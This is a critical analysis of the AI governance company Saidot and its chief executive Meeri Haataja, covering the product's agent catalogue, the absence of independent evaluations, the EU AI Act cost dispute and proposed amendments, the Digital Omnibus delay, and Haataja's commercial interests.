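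In 2026 Saidot also began to call its platform "agent-first", for example in the directory of Numeum, a French technology trade association. An AI agent is a program that can take actions, such as sending emails or changing records, with little supervision. Saidot's Agent Catalogue records each agent's purpose, its degree of autonomy, the tools it can use and the risks it inherits. According to CybersecTools' *Saidot AI Governance Platform*, the catalogue connects to Microsoft's service for running agents.

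The extra fields are well chosen. If the supermarket's program could send rejection letters itself, a bad ranking could lead to an applicant's rejection without the recruiter stepping in. An inventory that recorded only the underlying model would not show that change. But a catalogue entry describes what an agent is supposed to be able to do, so it is useful only if it matches the agent's actual permissions.

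### Is there evidence that it works?

No independent evaluation of the platform seems to be public, and no customer has published measured results. G2 had no user reviews of it in May 2026, and GetApp had none in November. Software Advice, a directory owned by G2, has no ratings either. The catalogue of AI tools at OECD.AI, the OECD's AI policy site, repeats Saidot's claim that the platform makes governance "faster and cheaper", but its user experience section is empty.

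Other apparent endorsements add little evidence of the platform's quality. AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) included Saidot among its ethical AI platforms but reported no test. Microsoft's head of responsible AI praised the platform's "efficiency and high quality" in the press release for the two companies' integration. The platform's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers information security, not the quality of its advice about AI risks.

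The closest thing to a customer story is *AI governance as an enabler for scaling enterprise AI* (2026), a 26-minute webinar with Saidot in which Vivicta describes its experience of introducing AI governance. The announcement advertises "measurable business value" but includes no measurements. Jora Gill's praise for the Scottish register is more specific, but it dates from 2023 and is about a public register.

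Specialist business software with few customers often attracts no reviews, so none of this means that the product is bad. A fair test would not be difficult. Two teams could assess the same AI systems, one with Saidot and one with a spreadsheet, and an outside expert could compare the risks each team found and the time it took.

### Records and safety

The larger objection, which applies to every product of this kind, is that a company can fill in every field, attach a document to every control and still use a program that treats applicants unfairly. Worse, the complete record may persuade managers that someone has dealt with the problem. Cath and Jansen's warning about "ethics theater" fits an internal inventory even better than a public register, because residents and journalists can't see the inventory. Auditors are the only outsiders who might read it, so most of the pressure that Floridi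 and Nieuwenhuizen attributed to possible outside readers is gone.

Records also go out of date. Sammut (2026), in *Most enterprise AI governance is already out of date*, argued that governance which cannot keep up with the technology "isn't governing anything". Saidot makes a similar complaint about spreadsheets. Its graph should help when the library records a new risk in a model, but it cannot help when a recruiter starts using a program in a new way without telling anyone.

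*AI Governance Platforms*, the research firm Gartner's definition of the market, is stricter. Since November 2025 it has required platforms to enforce policies automatically while an AI system is running. According to GetApp, Saidot's software can receive warnings from running systems and open an incident or a new review. Public descriptions of the software do not mention blocking an action, so it is unclear whether it would meet Gartner's definition.

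Even so, companies have good reason to keep an inventory. Without one, a company cannot tell which of its programs are affected when a supplier discloses a flaw in a model, and it cannot test a system it doesn't know it has. Młodawski and Wolniak, in *Lightweight AI Governance (LAIG) Framework for SMEs*, point out that even lower-risk systems need watching in case their use changes and the original class no longer fits. A good inventory makes such checks possible, and companies should judge it by how many checks and changes it leads to.

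### Demand after the postponement

The delay is bad for Saidot in the short term. The August 2026 deadline would have been its best sales argument, and buyers now have another 16 months before the rules on recruitment, credit and similar uses apply. Saidot ended 2024 with little cash, so the delay may hurt it more than it hurts larger competitors.

Others in the trade say little has changed. FinTech Global's *Brussels delays high-risk AI rules, not the rulebook itself* reports the view of AscentAI, a compliance software company, that firms still need to list their AI systems, classify them and assign responsibility for each. National Law Review also warned against treating the Omnibus as a broad pause. Other duties do already apply, and preparation takes time. But no article of the Act requires every company to keep an AI inventory, and AscentAI has a commercial interest in firms continuing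 this work.

The Omnibus may also reduce demand for Saidot's ready-made templates, one part of what it sells, because official versions would compete with them. The Omnibus requires the EU's AI Office to develop a questionnaire, including an automated tool, for assessing effects on fundamental rights, and the Commission to produce a simpler documentation form for small and medium-sized companies.

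The exemption for older systems removes some private employers from the high-risk rules entirely, which takes away a reason to buy a compliance platform. But anyone relying on the exemption may have to show when that type of system first reached the market and that its design has not changed significantly since. Suppliers update AI products often, so a dated record of versions would be valuable, and an inventory is a natural place to keep one.

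## Meeri Haataja's positions on AI governance

Since 2019 Haataja has argued that governments should tell the public about the AI they use, and that companies gain from clear rules. She has done so as Saidot's chief executive and, for some years, also as chair of groups drafting ethical rules for AI.

### Policy roles

Haataja chaired the ethics working group of Finland's national AI programme, which submitted its final report in March 2019. According to her profile at the Berkman Klein Center, she started a national ethics challenge in which more than 70 organisations committed to using AI ethically and defining their own principles. This was a fairly modest demand, since an organisation could meet it with a one-page statement of intent. It is unclear how many wrote their principles, or whether any changed a project as a result.

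According to FCAI's *Aurora AI plans to revolutionize public services*, the working group also joined FCAI Society, an interdisciplinary group of Finnish experts, in looking for ethical risks in AuroraAI. AuroraAI is the Ministry of Finance's plan for AI-based public services.

Haataja also chaired a programme to create AI ethics certificates at the IEEE, an international engineering association that develops technical standards. Certification is more demanding than a pledge because an assessor checks a particular system against set criteria. The IEEE's criteria included transparency, accountability and bias, and the work led to a certification scheme called CertifAIEd. In September 2026, AI Magazine described both the national and IEEE posts as former.

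Haataja became an affiliate of the Berkman Klein Center in 2019 and is now listed among its alumni. ArcticStartup, reporting on Saidot's 2023 funding round, said she was on the safety advisory board of Snap, the company behind Snapchat. It is not publicly known whether she is still on the board or what she advised.

### The case for openness

In 2019, Haataja appealed mainly to companies' self-interest. She gave them four reasons to invest in AI ethics: money, reputation, legal compliance and contractual requirements. AI was becoming more influential, its failures were becoming more visible, and organisations were sharing more data with one another. Companies were therefore asking for regulation to bring "much-needed clarity and predictability into the risky business of algorithms", as she put it in a passage quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Why Do Companies and Cities Invest in AI Ethics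 and Governance?* (2019).

The contractual motive is the most interesting of the four because it can work without a law. If a bank buys software only from suppliers who can explain how they tested it, those suppliers have to document their tests. The other motives are weaker when nobody outside the company can see the harm.

Her argument about government rested more on principle. In *Tekoälyn käyttö ja eettinen pohdinta suomalaisessa yhteiskunnassa*, a talk on AI and ethics in Finnish society, Haataja (2019) started from Finland's constitution. It requires public authorities to base their use of power on law, and it makes their documents public unless a law restricts access. The country's openness act is meant to let people monitor how officials use that power and public money. Haataja applied the same reasoning to algorithms: "Without transparency we have no means to monitor any other ethics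 principles".

This is slightly too strong. Without knowing anything about the software, a researcher could compare a benefits office's decisions and discover that it rejects one group more often than another. But the researcher would need some information about the software to find out why, and people can hardly challenge an automated decision if they don't know that it was automated.

Haataja did not think that everyone needed the same information. Her talk set out four levels:

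- plain descriptions that an authority publishes for citizens
- information for the staff who operate a system
- further detail for citizens who ask for it
- full disclosure for independent auditors

She also proposed twelve categories of information, including the accuracy of a system's predictions, the results of bias tests and whether any third party had audited it. Helsinki's register, which opened a year later, was less ambitious, as its parking chatbot entry shows. Haataja may have intended some of the information in her plan only for auditors or for people who asked, but the plan would have addressed several complaints critics later made about the registers.

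The categories came from a project to standardise what Finnish public bodies tell citizens about AI. Its members were Espoo, Helsinki, the social insurance institution Kela, the Ministry of Justice, the innovation fund Sitra and Saidot. Haataja also called for an independent body to oversee algorithms in the Finnish public sector. That proposal is important to her case because Nieuwenhuizen's Dutch interviews suggest that publishing a list does little by itself for regulators and campaigners.

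Haataja ended the talk by suggesting that, in future, the most unethical choice in health care might be not to ask an AI for a second opinion.

### What would the AI Act cost?

In 2021 Haataja joined a dispute over how much the draft AI Act would cost. Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, had estimated that it would cost the EU economy €31 billion over five years. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, he estimated that a small or medium-sized company using a high-risk system would pay up to €400,000.

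Haataja and Joanna Bryson, professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, replied in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* (2021). They called the Center a "high-profile US lobbyist" and said it had confused the European Commission's own impact assessment with a study by outside consultants. The Commission had used that study selectively, leaving out some categories of cost.

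The consultants agreed that Mueller had misused their work. CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the study, explained in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) how he had probably reached his figures. The study had estimated that compliance would add 17% to the cost of a high-risk system for a company with no such measures already in place. Mueller seemed to have applied that 17% to all investment in AI. CEPS assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk, which alone would reduce the €31 billion to about €3 billion.

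The figure for small companies is harder to dismiss. Nearly all of it is the cost of a quality management system, the written procedures that a provider of high-risk AI must have. CEPS estimated that a new system costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. Mueller seems to have added the annual maintenance cost to the highest setup cost. The Commission left this cost out because it believed most companies making AI already had such procedures, and its staff called including it "misleading", according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021).

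Haataja and Bryson (2022), in *Reflections on the EU's AI Act*, presented the Commission's much lower estimates:

| Cost | Who pays | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First compliance, for a typical €170,000 project | Provider | €6,000–7,000 |
| Outside assessment, where the law requires one | Provider | €3,000–7,500 |
| Human oversight | Deployer | €5,000–8,000 a year |

They found most of these figures reasonable and "in line with our practical experience", but gave no data from that experience. They also warned that costs could become disproportionate if lawmakers required outside assessment for more systems.

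Haataja and Bryson were right about the headline figure, but their own numbers are too low for a new company. A start-up with ten employees may not have the quality management system that a medical device manufacturer will already have, and €400,000 is more than Saidot's revenue in 2024. Lawmakers partly accepted this. The final Act let the smallest companies use a simplified system, and the Digital Omnibus proposal extended that to small and medium-sized ones, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*.

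Mueller told Tech Monitor that if companies already do much of what the Act requires, "surely that undermines the need for the law in the first place". The Commission answered that it could not leave fundamental rights and safety to companies' good will. Both points can be true, since the law would cost careful companies little and change little about what they do. Most of its costs and benefits would come from less careful companies.

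The dispute has not fully ended. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* later put the initial cost for a company with 50 workers making a high-risk product at €320,000 to €600,000.

### Proposed changes to the Act

Haataja and Bryson supported the draft Act overall but asked for eight changes. The final law met some of their requests.

| What they asked for | What the Act does |
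|---|---|
| State that all AI, and all software, falls under product law | Does not say so, but a separate 2024 directive on product liability covers software |
| Define AI by its uses and results, not by a list of techniques | Drops the list, but still defines AI partly by how it works |
| Connect the Act clearly to the GDPR | Requires providers to declare GDPR compliance if a high-risk system processes personal data |
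| Fine public authorities that break the rules | Lets each country decide how far to do so |
| Either ban police use of live facial recognition or regulate it | Bans it with exceptions, under tighter conditions |
| Stop demanding perfect data | Requires data to be free of errors "to the best extent possible" |
| Explain how duties grow with a start-up's reach | Simplifies some duties for small companies, but sets no general scale |
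| Involve the people whom AI affects | Gives civil society seats on an advisory forum, but does not make providers consult those affected |

These changes can't be credited to Haataja and Bryson, because others made many of the same criticisms, including the EU's data protection authorities, whose opinion they cited.

Their argument for fining public authorities is one of their best. Many of the most dangerous uses of AI are in government, so exempting government from fines would defeat much of the Act's purpose. It would also be unfair to suppliers, because a company could be fined for a faulty system while the agency using it had little reason to supervise it properly.

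On facial recognition, they pointed out that the draft allowed police to search for kidnapped children and wanted criminals. Because there are always some of both, these exceptions could justify leaving the cameras on permanently. The final Act partly addresses this, as police generally need prior authorisation and must limit each search by time, place and person. Haataja's own view had changed somewhat since 2019, when she blamed public mistrust for "extreme means of governing AI", especially for facial recognition. In 2022 she and Bryson called the Act's bans a victory for digital rights advocates.

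They were less convincing on complaints. The draft gave people no way to complain to an authority about harm from an AI system, and Haataja and Bryson defended this as logical because ordinary users lack the information and technical skill to judge whether a system complies. But a complainant doesn't need to prove a breach. A rejected job applicant can report that something seems wrong and let the authority investigate, as people already do under the GDPR. Haataja and Bryson did suggest that companies and authorities open feedback channels, but lawmakers went further and added a right to complain, as well as a right to an explanation of some decisions.

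Haataja and Bryson were most enthusiastic about the EU database of high-risk systems, which they expected to become "a key vehicle for public oversight". They wanted providers of any AI system to be able to join voluntarily. Journalists could use it to connect an incident with similar products elsewhere, and buyers could check that a product complied. They admitted it would expose providers to competitors and critics. The database will allow less public oversight of policing and migration, because the final Act keeps those entries private.

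Bryson, who had advised on the Act from its earliest stages, called the adopted law "a rock-solid piece of legislation" in *From Definition to Regulation* (2025). Haataja does not seem to have published a similar assessment of the final text.

### Generative AI, agents and the postponement

Haataja's recent public statements are much shorter and less fully argued than her papers with Bryson. In an October 2024 interview on the podcast How AI Happens, she said that risks from third parties are "way bigger" with generative AI. This makes sense because most companies using a language model bought access to it and cannot inspect how the supplier trained it.

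In the same interview she said that risk comes mainly from how people use a system and the setting they use it in. The supermarket's recruitment program illustrates this. She also said that risk is fine at an acceptable level, and that governance tries to keep it there. That leaves open who decides what is acceptable. The supermarket saves recruiters' time, but the applicants bear the risk of unfair rejection.

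Haataja does not seem to have taken a public position on the postponement of the high-risk rules. In October 2023 she shared a report on Bluesky that negotiators thought a 24-month transition too long and favoured 12 to 18 months. She called this "major if it holds", without saying whether she welcomed it. The shorter transition was not adopted.

Her earlier work suggests that she would have had doubts about missing standards as a reason for the delay. In 2022 she and Bryson wrote that companies should not use them as an excuse for poor documentation. Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, made the related point that the standards are voluntary, so the Act could legally apply without them. But Caroli thought the lack of national enforcement authorities was a more serious obstacle, and companies could not have solved that by preparing more.

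Soares (2026) warned in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that the exemption for systems already on the market could permanently leave some of the most sensitive ones outside the rules.

Haataja also does not seem to have set out her own position on AI agents, although Saidot now sells "agent-first" governance. In the February 2026 announcement with Vivicta, she said the two companies help customers "move from principles to practice", meaning that they help companies adopt AI. She had used almost the same phrase in her 2019 talk to mean telling citizens about government algorithms.

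### Commercial interest

Haataja has a commercial interest in these debates, since rules that require records make record-keeping software more valuable. She ran Saidot while chairing the IEEE's certification work and, for a time, the national ethics group. In her 2019 talk, she called for a shared transparency standard and then presented Saidot's platform, including its registers for algorithms. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* raised a general concern about the aims of partnerships between Finnish authorities and companies, though its example was the care sector, not Saidot.

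Two recommendations in the 2022 paper match Saidot's products almost exactly. Haataja and Bryson wrote that small companies would probably benefit more from compliance tools than from occasional advice from national authorities, and that organisations would need to keep systematic records of their AI, for example in AI registers. The byline identifies Haataja as Saidot's chief executive, but the paper does not mention that Saidot sold such products.

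The claim about compliance tools deserves the most scepticism. The paper offers no evidence for it, and no independent evaluation has since shown that Saidot's own tool works. Free advice from a regulator might well be more useful to a start-up that doesn't know whether its product is high-risk.

Saidot's research on business opinion also needs caution. MSP Channel's *EU AI Act seen as a positive move* reported Saidot's finding that 62% of business leaders at companies using AI felt positive about the Act. This supports Haataja's 2019 claim that companies want regulation, but leaders who approve of a law may not be willing to pay for compliance. Saidot also found that 82% agreed that AI governance and ethics are important, a statement few people would reject.

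Other positions fit her commercial interest less well. She and Bryson wanted certification to count as evidence of care but to be voluntary, although she had chaired a certification programme and compulsory rules would have created more compliance work. Her view that most risk comes from the context of use also implies a limit on what Saidot can automate.

Haataja's low cost estimates helped to defend a law that would bring Saidot customers, but they also make its software look expensive. At the November 2026 price, its smallest plan covers two systems and costs €6,000 a year for each. That is about as much as the Commission expected a provider to spend on first making a system comply. A small company that believed Haataja's figures would have good reason to try a spreadsheet first, although the software might save some of the compliance work and covers more than the Act.

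Her interest matters much less where readers can check the reasoning. The case for fining public authorities depends on incentives that anyone can examine, and the objection to the €31 billion estimate depends on arithmetic. CEPS confirmed that objection, although it was defending its own study. The constitutional argument for openness would be just as good if Saidot did not exist, and a government could act on it with a free template and a public web page.
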